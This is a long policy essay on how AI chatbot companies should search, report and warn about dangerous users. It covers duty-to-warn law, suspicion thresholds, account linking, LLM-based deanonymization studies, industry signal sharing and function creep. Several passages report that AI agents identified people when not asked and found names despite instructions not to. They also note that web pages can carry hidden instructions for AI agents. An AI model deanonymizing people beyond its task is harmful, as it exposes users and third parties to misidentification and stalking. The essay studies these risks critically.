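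A company that learns of child sexual abuse material must report it to NCMEC, and the process can be fully automatic. In the Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Tolbert* (2024), AOL's software reported emails that no one at the company had opened. No general federal law requires companies to report threats of violence.

Congress could create one, but like the EU's duty to report threats, it could discourage companies from looking for them. De Mello Barreto suggests that companies might move their models onto users' own devices or use encryption that keeps them from reading the chats. Google made such a change for location records in 2025 and says it can no longer answer warrants like the one in *Chatrie*. Such changes protect harmless users very well, but they would also have hidden the Tumbler Ridge account from the people who flagged it.

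### Does a company have to warn a possible victim?

In the United States, people generally have no legal duty to stop a stranger from hurting someone else. *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) made an exception for therapists. Prosenjit Poddar told his doctors at a university hospital that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her.

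California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the likely victim. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counts 29 US states that now require therapists to warn or protect people and 17 that only permit them to.

Lior favours a narrow version of the duty for AI companies because, like therapists, they may have special knowledge of a danger and can often act on it with little effort. She also argues that warning someone is easier to justify for a chatbot company than for a therapist because the company owes its users less confidentiality. That argument has weakened since she made it in April, because *Chatrie* makes it harder to say that people give up their privacy when they confide in software, even if the ruling protects them only from the state.

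She acknowledges the difficulties. Trained therapists struggle to predict violence, and a reviewer at an AI company may have no clinical training and no chance to question the user. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, far more than any therapist has patients, so even a careful company would wrongly report many people. The duty is also hard to apply when there is no named victim. Poddar had named Tarasoff, but violent talk with a chatbot often has no identifiable target (Fortune, 2026).

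The words "should determine" greatly affect how much a company will investigate. If a company has to act only on what its staff have already learned, it doesn't have to search further. If it can also be liable for what it would have learned from a user's old chats, a cautious company will search far more of them. Lior thinks courts would not excuse a company that deliberately avoided looking. That seems right for a company that ignores its own alerts, but it shouldn't become a general duty to read everyone's history.

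#### The lawsuits

The largest group of cases concerns the Tumbler Ridge shooting. In September, British Columbia added its own lawsuit to the victims' (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province says OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to tell the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

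OpenAI first argued that Canadian courts should hear the victims' cases, claiming that British Columbia's interest "far outweighs" California's (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In a filing that became public on 7 December, it also denied having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*). The court had not yet ruled on that argument.

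In the same filing, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. This helps OpenAI answer the claim that ChatGPT assisted her, but it helps less on the duty to warn, because that many refusals gave the company many signs of trouble. OpenAI could reply that a refusal by software doesn't mean a person knew of a threat, and many of the refusals may have had nothing to do with the attack.

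Other cases raise the same question. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman in the 2025 Florida State University shooting planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Lior describes a suit against Google by the father of Jonathan Gavalas, who died by suicide after what the complaint calls a romantic relationship with Google's chatbot Gemini. The complaint alleges that Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks without restricting it.

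In both the Gavalas and Tumbler Ridge cases, the plaintiffs say the company already had the warning signs, so a court could rule for them without deciding that anyone should have searched further.

### Matching suspicion to intrusion

The American legal scholar Christopher Slobogin would make the police scale more gradual. In *Privacy at Risk* (2007), he argues that the justification for a search should be roughly proportional to its intrusiveness. Searching a bedroom would need much more justification than a glance, with many levels in between. He and Joseph Schumacher had earlier asked people to rate the intrusiveness of different police actions. Respondents rated a police search of their bank records as more intrusive than a pat-down, although US law required suspicion only for the pat-down.

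Slobogin was writing about the police, but his principle suits AI moderators well because they can search in so many ways. The table shows one way to apply it to the five scopes of search.

| Scope | Before software looks | Before a person reads |
|---|---|---|
| Request | No suspicion | A flag on the message |
| Conversation | No suspicion | A flag that points to particular words |
| Account history | Specific facts suggesting that this user may hurt someone | The same facts for related passages, and something close to probable cause for the whole history |
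| Linked accounts | The same facts, plus good evidence that one person owns both accounts | The same as for account history, once the link is secure |
| External traces | Specific facts suggesting serious harm, plus good evidence of identity | Reasonable suspicion for one relevant post, and something close to probable cause for a profile of the user's life |

The thresholds should depend on what the moderator is likely to expose, because a wider scope isn't always more intrusive. One public post by the man with the blocked number might reveal less than a week of his private chats. A narrow search for the ex-girlfriend's name should need less suspicion than a search of everything he has written.

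The main objection to a gradual scale is that a worried reviewer can get around it by describing a search as slightly less intrusive or a suspicion as slightly stronger. In *Chatrie* the Supreme Court rejected a grace period for short searches partly because nobody could say whether the period should last two hours or six days. Slobogin's principle is safer if the company fixes a few levels in advance and makes reviewers write down which facts meet them.

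### Why more data makes suspicion cheaper

A threshold protects people only if it's hard to reach by accident. In *Big Data and Predictive Reasonable Suspicion* (2015), the legal scholar Andrew Guthrie Ferguson argues that large databases weaken the *Terry* standard even though its wording stays the same. The detective in *Terry* didn't know who the men were, so he had to rely on what he saw them do. An officer today can identify someone and quickly find old arrests, associates, purchases and posts. With that much material, the officer can easily put together enough specific facts to justify a stop.

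An AI moderator has the same advantage, and its records are more personal. Most long histories contain something that looks sinister out of context, so a moderator that can browse someone's history before deciding whether it has reasonable suspicion will nearly always find a reason to suspect them.

The evidence must therefore come before the search. In *Chatrie* the Supreme Court repeated an old rule that a search is "good or bad when it starts", whatever it finds. A company could follow this rule by recording the grounds for a search before opening anything new. It should also require the facts to point to a particular kind of harm. A question about knives, an angry message about a boss and a search for a bus timetable are all specific facts, but even together they don't do that.

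Ferguson thinks more data can sometimes help suspects by showing that a suspicious person is harmless, and he suggests that officers should have to consider such information. The custody case in the man's account is an example. Still, a company shouldn't start a search it couldn't otherwise justify in the hope of clearing him, since the same hope would justify searching anyone.

### Can statistics alone make someone a suspect?

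Suppose a company finds that users who mention a recent break-up, write mostly at night and ask about addresses are 50 times as likely as others to be stalkers. The man fits this description, but it isn't obvious that the company has any evidence about him.

Philosophers have argued about this question for decades using an example from L. Jonathan Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid. If the organizers sue a spectator at random, it's more likely than not that he got in without paying. Most people think it would be wrong to make him pay damages on that basis, though they might accept the testimony of a witness who was wrong just as often.

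In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson suggests that the witness's testimony has the right causal connection with the facts. If the witness saw the man climb the fence, that helps explain the testimony. The number of unpaid seats has no such connection with what the man did. In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher argue that if the man had paid, the witness would probably have said something different, but the statistics would have been almost the same. The man also has less reason to pay if he can be liable either way.

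The last point applies especially to moderators. A man who is told that threats lead to an investigation can avoid one by not making threats, but he can't do much to avoid one if break-ups and late nights can lead to it.

Frederick Schauer, in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), doubts that individual evidence is so different from statistical evidence. We trust an eyewitness because people with a clear view are usually right, and that is a generalization too. An AI moderator's score is hard to classify as either kind, because it depends on a person's own words, but the software interprets them by their resemblance to what other people have written.

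Schauer is probably right that no clean line exists, but there is still a useful difference. "I'm going to wait outside her house" is evidence that this man has a plan, because he probably wouldn't have written it without one (unless it was for his novel). He would be just as lonely without a plan, so his loneliness isn't evidence of one. A company could let statistical patterns make an answer more cautious, because that burdens him little. It should have at least one fact about what he has said or done that points to the harm before anyone opens his history.

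### Old anger and new threats

A long history also tempts a reviewer to judge what sort of person the user is. Rule 404 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence restricts this kind of reasoning at trial. The prosecution generally can't prove that someone committed an assault by showing that he is a violent person, but it may use earlier acts for other purposes, such as to prove a motive, a plan or an intention. In *Michelson v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court explained that character evidence is restricted because "it is said to weigh too much with the jury", not because it is irrelevant.

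This rule applies to trials, and the police may consider a suspect's record much earlier. A moderator needn't follow it strictly either. But the moderator's reviewers face the same temptation as a jury, perhaps a stronger one, because they can read hundreds of unguarded messages without ever meeting the person who wrote them. Some models already become more cautious when a user mentions a mental health condition, which is even weaker evidence of a particular plan than a bad temper is.

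The exceptions to Rule 404 provide a good test for old chats. A message from last winter asking when the ex-girlfriend leaves work could show a plan, but one about screaming at a referee shows only that the man loses his temper. Some messages, such as repeated fantasies about hurting her, show both, and a reviewer should count these for what they show about her safety. The rest of his bad behaviour should stay out of the file.

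### Does prevention need less suspicion than punishment?

So far the scale looks much too strict when someone's life is in danger. If a company waited until it was 45% sure that the man would attack his ex-girlfriend, it would ignore many serious risks. Courts punish people for what they have already done and can wait for evidence, but a company trying to stop an attack may have only one chance.

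This argument has some support in US law. The officer in *Terry* could check for a weapon before he had grounds for an arrest, partly because he might otherwise have been shot. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled that an anonymous tip about a teenager with a gun at a bus stop didn't justify searching him, but it left open whether a tip about a bomb would need to be as reliable. Slobogin also relaxes his principle when a search is meant to prevent serious and imminent harm. And as the earlier calculations showed, a low probability can justify action when a miss would be much worse than a false alarm.

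For an AI moderator, this is a good reason to lower the threshold for mild measures and narrow searches. If the man says he will be outside her house tonight, staff should read his recent messages about her at once, even if they think he is probably exaggerating. It's a weaker reason to lower the threshold when he has only asked an ambiguous question, because the company can withhold the address without investigating him.

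Prevention also stops being a purpose separate from law enforcement when it relies mainly on the police. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled against a public hospital in South Carolina that had tested pregnant patients for cocaine and given the results to the police. The hospital said it wanted to get the women into treatment and protect their babies. But it used the threat of arrest to do so, and the police had helped design the programme, so the court refused to exempt the testing from the ordinary rules on searches.

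A chatbot company's users face a risk similar to that of a public hospital's patients. The Florida woman who called Claude a "diary" faces a felony charge for what she wrote there. A company can reasonably read a few more messages on weak suspicion if the likely result is a gentler answer or an offer of help. When the same reading could send someone to jail, the company should have better grounds before it starts, unless someone may be hurt while it waits.

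## May a moderator link accounts and search the public web?

When a search goes beyond the user's own account, the moderator has to work out whose information it is reading. In the address example, the second account and the post about a crime novel may not be the man's. If either belongs to someone else, the moderator has investigated a stranger and learned nothing about the man from it.

A company can match two accounts on its own service, accept a warning about a user from another company, or search the web for someone it knows by a name or pseudonym. Matching accounts to enforce a ban is fairly easy to defend, but searching the web is much harder and probably needs something like an explicit threat to justify it.

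### Matching accounts on one service

To match two accounts, a company compares the details they share. Each kind of evidence can also have an innocent explanation.

| Evidence | What a match suggests | How it can point to the wrong person |
|---|---|---|
| Device or browser | Someone used both accounts on one machine | A family shares a tablet, or sells it |
| Internet address | Both accounts used one connection | A university or mobile network puts many people behind one address |
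| Payment card | One person paid for both accounts | A parent or employer pays for several people |
| Phone number | One person can receive messages for both accounts | A phone company gives an old number to a new customer |
| Writing style | Both users have the same habits of spelling and phrasing | Many people write alike, or an AI model wrote the text |
| Stated facts | Both users mention the same town, job and illness | Two people fit the description, or one of them made it up |

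Phone companies often reassign old numbers, so a moderator that relied on a phone number alone to link accounts could blame a new customer for the previous owner's threats. In *Security and Privacy Risks of Number Recycling at Mobile Carriers in the United States* (2021), Kevin Lee and Arvind Narayanan checked 259 numbers that two phone companies were offering to new customers and found that 171 were still linked to existing accounts on popular websites.

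A shared device or card also doesn't show who was typing. If the man's teenage son opened the second account on the family laptop, the company would be right that the accounts share a device but wrong to blame the father for the son's question. A shared internet address wouldn't help much, because everyone in the house uses the same connection. A message from the new account complaining about the old account's ban would be much better evidence.

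The best reason to match accounts is to stop banned users from coming back. A ban achieves little if the user can just open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did on ChatGPT. Software can compare devices and payment details without anyone reading the chats, and a user who loses an account by mistake can appeal. The company needs a more reliable match before it uses the second account's chats as evidence of a planned attack, because a mistake could send the police to the wrong person's house.

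### How well can language models match people?

Device and payment records rarely help when the accounts are on different services, so an investigator has to rely on what people write. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can link accounts this way. The system relied mainly on facts and interests people mentioned, such as a profession or an unusual hobby. By contrast, researchers who study writing style usually try to exclude subject matter, and a well-known series of tests in that field used only about 100 authors at a time.

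The researchers tested the system on cases where they already knew the answer. For one test, they found 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then asked the system to find each person's forum account. For the other two tests, they split each Reddit user's posts into two sets and asked the system to match them. The table shows how many people it matched correctly at two levels of precision (the share of proposed matches that are right).

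| What the system had to match | Accounts to choose from | Matched at 90% precision | Matched at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A LinkedIn profile and a Hacker News account | About 89,000 | 54% | 45% |
| One person's Reddit comments from before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | 67% | 38% |
| One person's film reviews in Reddit's main film forum and in smaller ones | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |

At 99% precision, an older statistical method matched at most 0.2% of people in every test. The paper's headline result, 68% of people correctly matched at 90% precision, is for the LinkedIn test with only 1,000 forum accounts to choose from. Out of every 1,000 people, the system would match about 683 to the right account and 76 to the wrong one, and give no answer for the other 241.

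If a company used those matches to enforce bans, it would close about 76 strangers' accounts. Although the other 90% of matches were right, each stranger would be blamed for everything someone else wrote. He may also find it hard to clear his name. The system chose him because he resembles the other person, so a reviewer who checks his city, job and hobbies may become more confident in the mistake.

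In these tests, every person had a matching account for the system to find. Most of the people a moderator checks probably have no second account, but the software may still match some of them to a stranger. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this. Let m be the share of people who have a matching account. Of those people, the software matches a share h correctly and a share w wrongly. It also matches a share f of the people who have no other account. Then

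precision = (m × h) / (m × h + m × w + (1 − m) × f).

In the Reddit test with the one-year gap, the system matched about 67% of accounts to the right second account and about 7.5% to a wrong one. At those rates, about 90% of its matches are correct if everyone has a second account. If only one person in ten has one, and the system wrongly matches 5% of the people who don't (an invented figure), that share falls to about 56%. If one in 100 has one, it falls to about 12%.

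A company can avoid this by accepting only the matches the system is most confident about, but it will then miss most second accounts. Lermen and colleagues estimated that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, a simpler version of their system could still find about 9% of the matches at 90% precision.

The researchers also gave an AI agent descriptions of 338 Hacker News users, without their names, and let it search the web. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. These people had publicly linked their forum accounts to their real names, so they were probably easier to find than someone who is trying to hide.

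*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested newer models on 822 invented interviews based on real people who had discussed their work on Reddit. The best models named the right person in about 48% of them. In six of the set-ups, 18% to 45% of all the names a model proposed were right, but 89% to 97% of those it marked as highly confident were right. So a company should ignore a model's lower-confidence guesses. It would also have to test each model's confidence ratings, because Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 97% of the time when it rated its confidence "very high" but only 44% when it rated it "high".

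### Warnings from other companies

Another company may already know that a user is dangerous. Since 2023, Lantern, a programme run by an industry group called the Tech Coalition, has let companies warn each other about child sexual exploitation. Meta (2023), which provided the technology, argued that a predator banned from one site may move to another.

Each warning in Lantern, known as a signal, can be a web address, a hash that identifies a known file, a keyword or AI prompt, or information about an account. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, companies shared 983,602 signals that year, of which only 6,941 contained account information. Web addresses and hashes made up most of the rest. Lantern therefore mainly helps companies recognize abusive material, and it exposes much less than pooling users' chats would.

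A company may share a signal only if the law and its own published terms permit it, the signal concerns a breach of its rules against child sexual exploitation, and sharing it is necessary and proportionate. Staff must check the signal by hand before uploading it. A company that receives a signal must investigate on its own service and may act only if it finds a breach of its own rules there. When the suspect is a child, companies take extra care to verify the signal, and the Tech Coalition helps them limit who receives it.

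By the end of 2025, 31 companies had enrolled in Lantern, including three financial institutions. They reported action against 31,504 accounts that year, compared with 102,082 in the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. The drop is hard to interpret because companies report results voluntarily and the Tech Coalition treats its totals as minimums. In one case, after a warning from the video-streaming site Twitch, Meta found the Facebook account of a man who appeared to be coercing boys into making abuse material. Public information suggested that he was head coach at a UK children's football academy, and police later arrested him. In another case, signals from Meta helped the gaming company Roblox find alternate accounts of a user it had already banned.

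The 2025 report doesn't include the number of signals that pointed to the wrong person, so outsiders can't calculate how often the warnings are right. A false signal could also spread widely, and someone might lose a payment account as well as a social media account. Companies can comment on each other's signals but can delete only their own, so a company that finds an error in another's signal has to rely on the other company to remove it.

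Before the launch, the Tech Coalition commissioned the *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* from BSR, a consultancy. BSR warned that companies might share more of people's personal messages to make the signals useful, and that governments might demand the data. The Tech Coalition replied that it had carried out nine of the 19 recommendations and was pursuing or investigating the other ten.

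AI companies have started to join Lantern. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI has begun taking part.

A similar programme for violent threats would have to share much more about each user. A hash can identify an abuse image without revealing any messages, but a warning that a man may hurt his ex-girlfriend is hard to check without reading what he wrote. Lantern's rule that each company must investigate for itself would be even more important. Without it, three companies could ban the man because of one mistaken warning, and a fourth might think they had each independently found him dangerous.

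### May a company use anything that is public?

The argument for searching the web is that anyone may use public information. The man who posted about the crime novel chose to publish his post. His neighbours, his employer and any journalist may read it, so it seems odd to forbid the company that has to decide whether he is dangerous from reading it too. The American legal scholar William Prosser argued similarly in *Privacy* (1960) that merely following someone down a public street doesn't invade that person's privacy.

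Amy Boyer's murder is a strong example for this side. It's hard to see how searching for Liam Youens's website would have harmed any legitimate interest of his.

#### Contextual integrity

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), Helen Nissenbaum argues that every part of life, including life in public places, has norms about what information people may pass on and to whom. Under her theory of contextual integrity, information isn't free for any use just because it isn't private. The novelist wrote his post for people who like crime fiction. If a moderator uses it to decide whether he is a stalker, the company needs to justify that use, even though he never hid the post.

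The theory can permit the search. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), Nissenbaum allows a new use of information if it serves the values at stake better than the established practice does. Reading a public threat to protect the woman it names would surely qualify, but reading a novelist's posts because he asked an ambiguous question probably wouldn't.

People disagree about the norms for public posts. Many already assume that employers look up job applicants. If AI companies searched for their users often enough, people would come to expect that too, but the expectation wouldn't make the searches fair.

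#### Practical obscurity

In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), a journalist and a press group asked for the FBI's criminal record on Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. They argued that he had little privacy to protect, since arrests and convictions usually appear in public records. The US Supreme Court disagreed because it saw a "vast difference" between records scattered across courthouses and police stations and a computerized summary in one place. Few people would take the trouble to collect the scattered records, and the court thought this "practical obscurity" was worth protecting.

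A profile that a moderator builds from someone's old posts is a similar summary. But the case concerned a government file and a freedom-of-information law, so it doesn't stop a private company from reading the web.

Lermen and colleagues argue that language models have already ended practical obscurity for people who post under pseudonyms. Even if anyone with a few dollars can do the same search as a moderator, the moderator still has privacy to protect, because most people will never attract that interest. A moderator that looked up every suspicious user would expose many people whom nobody would otherwise have searched for.

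#### The mosaic argument

The mosaic argument is that many harmless facts can together reveal something private. US officials first used it to keep documents secret, claiming that an enemy could piece together scattered details. In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), a federal appeals court applied it to privacy. Police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. Anyone could have seen one trip, but no stranger would have watched them all, and a month of trips can reveal someone's religion, medical treatment or love affair. The Supreme Court upheld the result in 2012, mainly because the police had physically attached the tracker to the car.

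Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found that AI agents can identify people by combining clues that would not identify anyone on their own. They selected 40 search histories that the internet company AOL had released without names in 2006, leaving out those in which people identified themselves, such as by searching for their own names. An agent with web access identified ten of the people from clues such as a profession and a few local institutions, and the researchers confirmed its answers from public evidence. Each identification linked a named person to all the searches in their history, including any about illness or debt.

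An agent may identify someone even when nobody asks it to. In another test, Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases, although its instructions described an ordinary analysis task. A moderator checking only whether a user's story was plausible could therefore end up identifying the user.

In *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012), the legal scholar Orin Kerr objects that courts have no clear way to decide how many facts make a mosaic. A company can partly avoid this problem by limiting what a reviewer looks for instead of counting facts. If the reviewer looks only for public threats against the ex-girlfriend and ignores the rest, the search is much less likely to produce a portrait of the man's life.

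#### Human investigators already do this

Police officers, journalists and OpenAI's investigators read public posts. Lermen and colleagues accept that their system uses the same clues a skilled person would notice, and that its main advantage is lower cost. If a detective may read the posts of a man who has threatened to kill someone, it's hard to see why a program that reads the same posts harms the man more.

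This is a good argument for a single search after a threat, but a poor one for routine searches. A detective who needs hours for each search has to choose whom to investigate, and will usually want a reason. A company that pays a few dollars per search could look up everyone who asks for an address. Since time would no longer limit the number of searches, the company would need a rule about when to search.

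The case for a web search is strongest when the user has made a credible threat and the company lacks a fact that could save someone. If a man says he will kill "Anna" tonight, his public posts might show the police who she is and where to find her.

### What can go wrong on the open web?

A moderator might identify the wrong person. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, Reddit users compared pictures of the suspects with photos of a missing student, Sunil Tripathi, and decided that he was one of the bombers. Strangers sent his family abusive messages. He had nothing to do with the attack, and his body was later found in the water off Providence, Rhode Island.

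Software makes similar mistakes and may be slow to detect them. Wen and Li examined cases where the right name had appeared in the search results but the model chose someone else or gave no name. When it chose someone else, it named a specific wrong person 82% of the time. When they replaced true details in the interviews with false ones, several models detected the contradictions but treated them as transcription errors. This was often correct in the experiment, because the remaining details still pointed to the right person. But a moderator that did the same could dismiss evidence that it had identified the wrong person.

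A post can also be genuine but old or not serious. In January 2010 Paul Chambers joked on Twitter that he would blow up an English airport if it didn't reopen after snow. An off-duty airport manager found the post five days later while searching for the airport's name. Another manager thought the threat wasn't credible but passed it on anyway, and the police arrested Chambers. He lost his job, and a court convicted him of sending a menacing message. The High Court overturned the conviction in 2012. A web search makes cases like this more likely because it brings up jokes that the poster's friends would have understood but a moderator may not.

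People can plant evidence online. An angry former partner could open an account in the man's name and post threats from it. If the fake psychological reports described in the stalking lawsuit against OpenAI were online, a moderator that looked up the woman might believe them. A stalker who expects a search could plant evidence in his own favour, for example by spending an afternoon starting a blog about writing a crime novel. A web page can also contain hidden instructions for AI agents.

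The search also exposes people who never used the service. A moderator checking the man's story might look up his ex-girlfriend and find the town she has moved to. If the same model is answering him, it now has the information it was supposed to keep from him. Telling it not to reveal this may not be enough. Wen and Li instructed models not to identify anyone, but in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already found it. It would be safer to stop the model from searching for her.

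Finally, a web search affects people unequally. In Lermen and colleagues' film test, the system matched 3.1% of users who had discussed only one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more. Someone who has posted since childhood or runs a business through social media is far easier to find than someone who rarely posts. A gay teenager in a hostile town may have nowhere except the internet to talk about his life. Public posts can sometimes clear such people, but they also give a suspicious reviewer more to misread. Someone planning an attack who knows about the search can avoid posting.

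## Do safety searches spread beyond their first purpose?

A company that builds a tool to search the web for someone who has threatened to kill a woman tonight could later use it on a man who asked how to find an address. Governments have often extended search powers similarly, although courts and expiry dates have cut some back. AI moderation has a much shorter history, but OpenAI has already loosened its published standard for calling the police since August 2025. It had a good reason for that change, but may not have a good reason for the next one.

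### What counts as function creep

Critics call this kind of spread function creep. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as a change in a data system's "proper activity", meaning what the system is supposed to do, that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. A change is transformative if it makes the system into a different kind of thing, and imperceptible if it looks like one more small extension, so that nobody argues about it. For Koops, this lack of acknowledgement separates creep from ordinary innovation, so even a bad change isn't creep if a company proposes it openly and wins the argument.

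A moderator's searches can spread in four ways:

- They can acquire new purposes, as when software that looks for threats of violence starts looking for drug dealing.
- New people can use the data, as when immigration officials obtain chats that the company kept for its own reviewers.
- The trigger can become lower, as when staff who used to open old chats after an explicit threat start opening them after an angry message.
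- The scope of the search can widen, for example from one conversation to the open web.

A lower trigger for searches is probably the easiest kind of spread to miss, because the company's stated purpose stays the same. If its staff started reading the old chats of everyone who asked about an address, the company could still say it searched only to prevent violence.

In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Kornweitz objects that definitions like Koops's make repurposing look exceptional, even though companies build algorithmic systems to be repurposed. This is true of language models, which can look for almost anything once someone rewrites their instructions, whereas software that matches known abuse images can't look for stalkers. But if every new use counts as creep, the term doesn't distinguish a change that people debated from one that nobody noticed, so Koops's narrower meaning is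 more useful for judging a company.

### Four powers that spread

#### Asylum seekers' fingerprints

In January 2003, European countries began using the Eurodac database of asylum seekers' fingerprints to work out which country was responsible for each application. The European Commission proposed giving the police access in 2009, dropped the idea, and proposed it again in 2012. Since July 2015, a law passed in 2013 has let national police forces and Europol search the database to investigate terrorism and other serious crimes. They must try certain other databases first and have reasonable grounds to think the search will help substantially.

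A 2024 law, in effect since June 2026, lowered the minimum age for fingerprinting in Eurodac, the EU's asylum database, from 14 to six. It also added facial images and gave the database a larger role in controlling irregular migration. Eurodac has therefore gained new users, new purposes and a wider scope. *The Impact of EURODAC in EU Migration Law* (Menezes Queiroz, 2019) argues that such databases contribute to "crimmigration", in which governments treat irregular migrants, asylum seekers and criminals alike.

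Lawmakers made these changes in public, so Koops's word "imperceptibly" doesn't fit them well. But open debate does less to justify the expansion here, because asylum seekers can't refuse to give their fingerprints and had no vote on who could search those prints.

#### British councils

Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 set rules for covert surveillance by the police, the intelligence services and many other public bodies, including local councils. Councils used the act to investigate some very minor suspicions. In 2008 Poole council secretly watched a couple and their three children for about three weeks to check whether they lived in a school's catchment area. Newspapers accused councils of using anti-terrorism powers for trivial matters, which was slightly unfair because the act had never been only about terrorism. In *The Grim RIPA* (2010), the campaign group Big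 Brother Watch counted 8,575 surveillance operations by 372 councils in two years.

The main problem was that the act let councils watch people over almost any offence. A tribunal ruled in 2010 that Poole's surveillance was unlawful, and Parliament then tightened the rules. Since November 2012, councils in England and Wales have needed a magistrate's approval for covert surveillance, and they can generally use it only for offences punishable by six months or more in prison.

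#### Australian phone and internet records

In 2015 Australia required phone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications, but not the content, for two years. The government argued that investigators needed the records for terrorism and other serious crimes. To reassure critics, it used the same law to cut the number of agencies with direct access from about 80 to about 20.

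Another telecommunications law weakened that limit, because it let other public bodies demand records under their own legal powers. By 2018 an industry group had told Parliament that dozens of these bodies, including local councils, had asked for data. A parliamentary committee recommended in 2020 that the government close this route. The Australian case fits Koops's definition better than Eurodac does, since Parliament had publicly debated a short list of agencies while many more could still demand records.

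Another safeguard did hold. The 2015 law banned people from using the stored records in most civil lawsuits, and the government kept the ban after a 2017 review.

#### Visitors' social media

In December 2016 the US government began asking travellers from countries in its visa-waiver programme for their social media accounts. Answering was optional. Since 2019 nearly all visa applicants, about 15 million people a year by the government's estimate, have had to list the accounts they used in the previous five years. Officials justified this mainly as a way to find terrorists and other security threats.

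In June 2025 the State Department told foreign students to make their social media profiles public. According to press reports, it instructed officials to look for hostility to American citizens, culture, government or founding principles. In December it extended the reviews to skilled workers on H-1B visas, and border officials proposed making the question about social media accounts compulsory for visa-waiver travellers. The reviews began as a check for terrorists and now partly check political opinions, which is a new purpose even if officials still call it security.

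The expansion was interrupted in April 2021, when a White House office rejected an earlier plan to collect more social media details because the Department of Homeland Security hadn't shown that they would be useful. But that refusal didn't bind the next administration, just as the Commission's retreat over Eurodac lasted only until 2012.

### Powers that shrank

These four cases show that function creep happens and that written limits don't always prevent it. They can't show how often it happens, since they are well known partly because the powers spread. Few people write about a database that officials have used for one purpose for 20 years.

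Some powers have also shrunk. In 2006, after bombings in Madrid and London, the EU adopted its Data Retention Directive, which required companies to keep communications records for six months to two years. The EU's highest court annulled it in 2014 as disproportionate, but some countries kept similar national laws, and governments have argued for new ones ever since.

An expiry date helped end the US National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The agency had collected the records for years when Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed its surveillance in 2013. In May 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that the Patriot Act didn't authorize the programme. The section the government relied on was due to expire on 1 June. Congress let it lapse, then restored it the next day with a ban on bulk collection. The agency stopped using the narrower replacement in 2019.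 The provision expired again in March 2020, and Congress did not renew it.

An expiry date helps because the power ends unless its supporters win a vote to keep it. They often win, as when EU governments restored the exception for scanning private messages less than four months after it ran out.

Vortex's *The Cliquet Effect and Antiterrorism Legislation* (2025) compares such laws to a ratchet, because some changes become difficult or impossible to reverse. Reversal does seem difficult, but the phone records programme and the British council rules are evidence that it is possible. In both cases, someone outside the agency could examine what it was doing and make it stop.

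### Has OpenAI's monitoring spread?

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) describes when the company would report a user to the police. OpenAI's April 2026 description differs in several ways.

| | August 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What leads to human review | Signs that a user is "planning to harm others" | "Potentially concerning activity" |
| Danger needed for a referral | "An imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | "An imminent and credible risk of harm to others" |
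| What OpenAI does then | It "may" tell the police | It tells the police |
| Target, means and timing | Not mentioned | The user need not have discussed them |
| Self-harm | No referrals, to respect users' privacy | Crisis support and possible alerts to parents, with no mention of whether OpenAI refers such cases |

Most of the changes make a referral more likely, although "credible" adds a condition. Some may just reflect looser writing. For example, the April text leaves out "serious physical", but the standard quoted in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) still included those words in February. The more important change is that OpenAI deliberately rewrote its criteria to allow referrals when a user hasn't spelled out a plan.

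A safety search can expand through an announced change, a correction, or creep. An announced change gives people a chance to object before it affects them. A correction changes a rule that was failing at its original purpose. Creep expands the search while appearing routine. These categories can overlap, since a company can announce an unjustified change or make a justified one without telling anyone.

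The new referral criteria look mostly like a correction. The old ones had clearly failed by missing somebody dangerous, and O'Leary openly told Canada's government that OpenAI had loosened them. But we can't tell from one missed attack how many harmless people the new criteria catch.

The company was also slow to tell its users about the change, which does resemble creep. O'Leary's letter in February 2026 said the work had begun several months earlier, so OpenAI may have applied looser criteria for some time while its August post still described the older standard. The April post then presented the flexible criteria without saying they were new, and Futurism noted that it didn't mention Tumbler Ridge.

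#### New purposes

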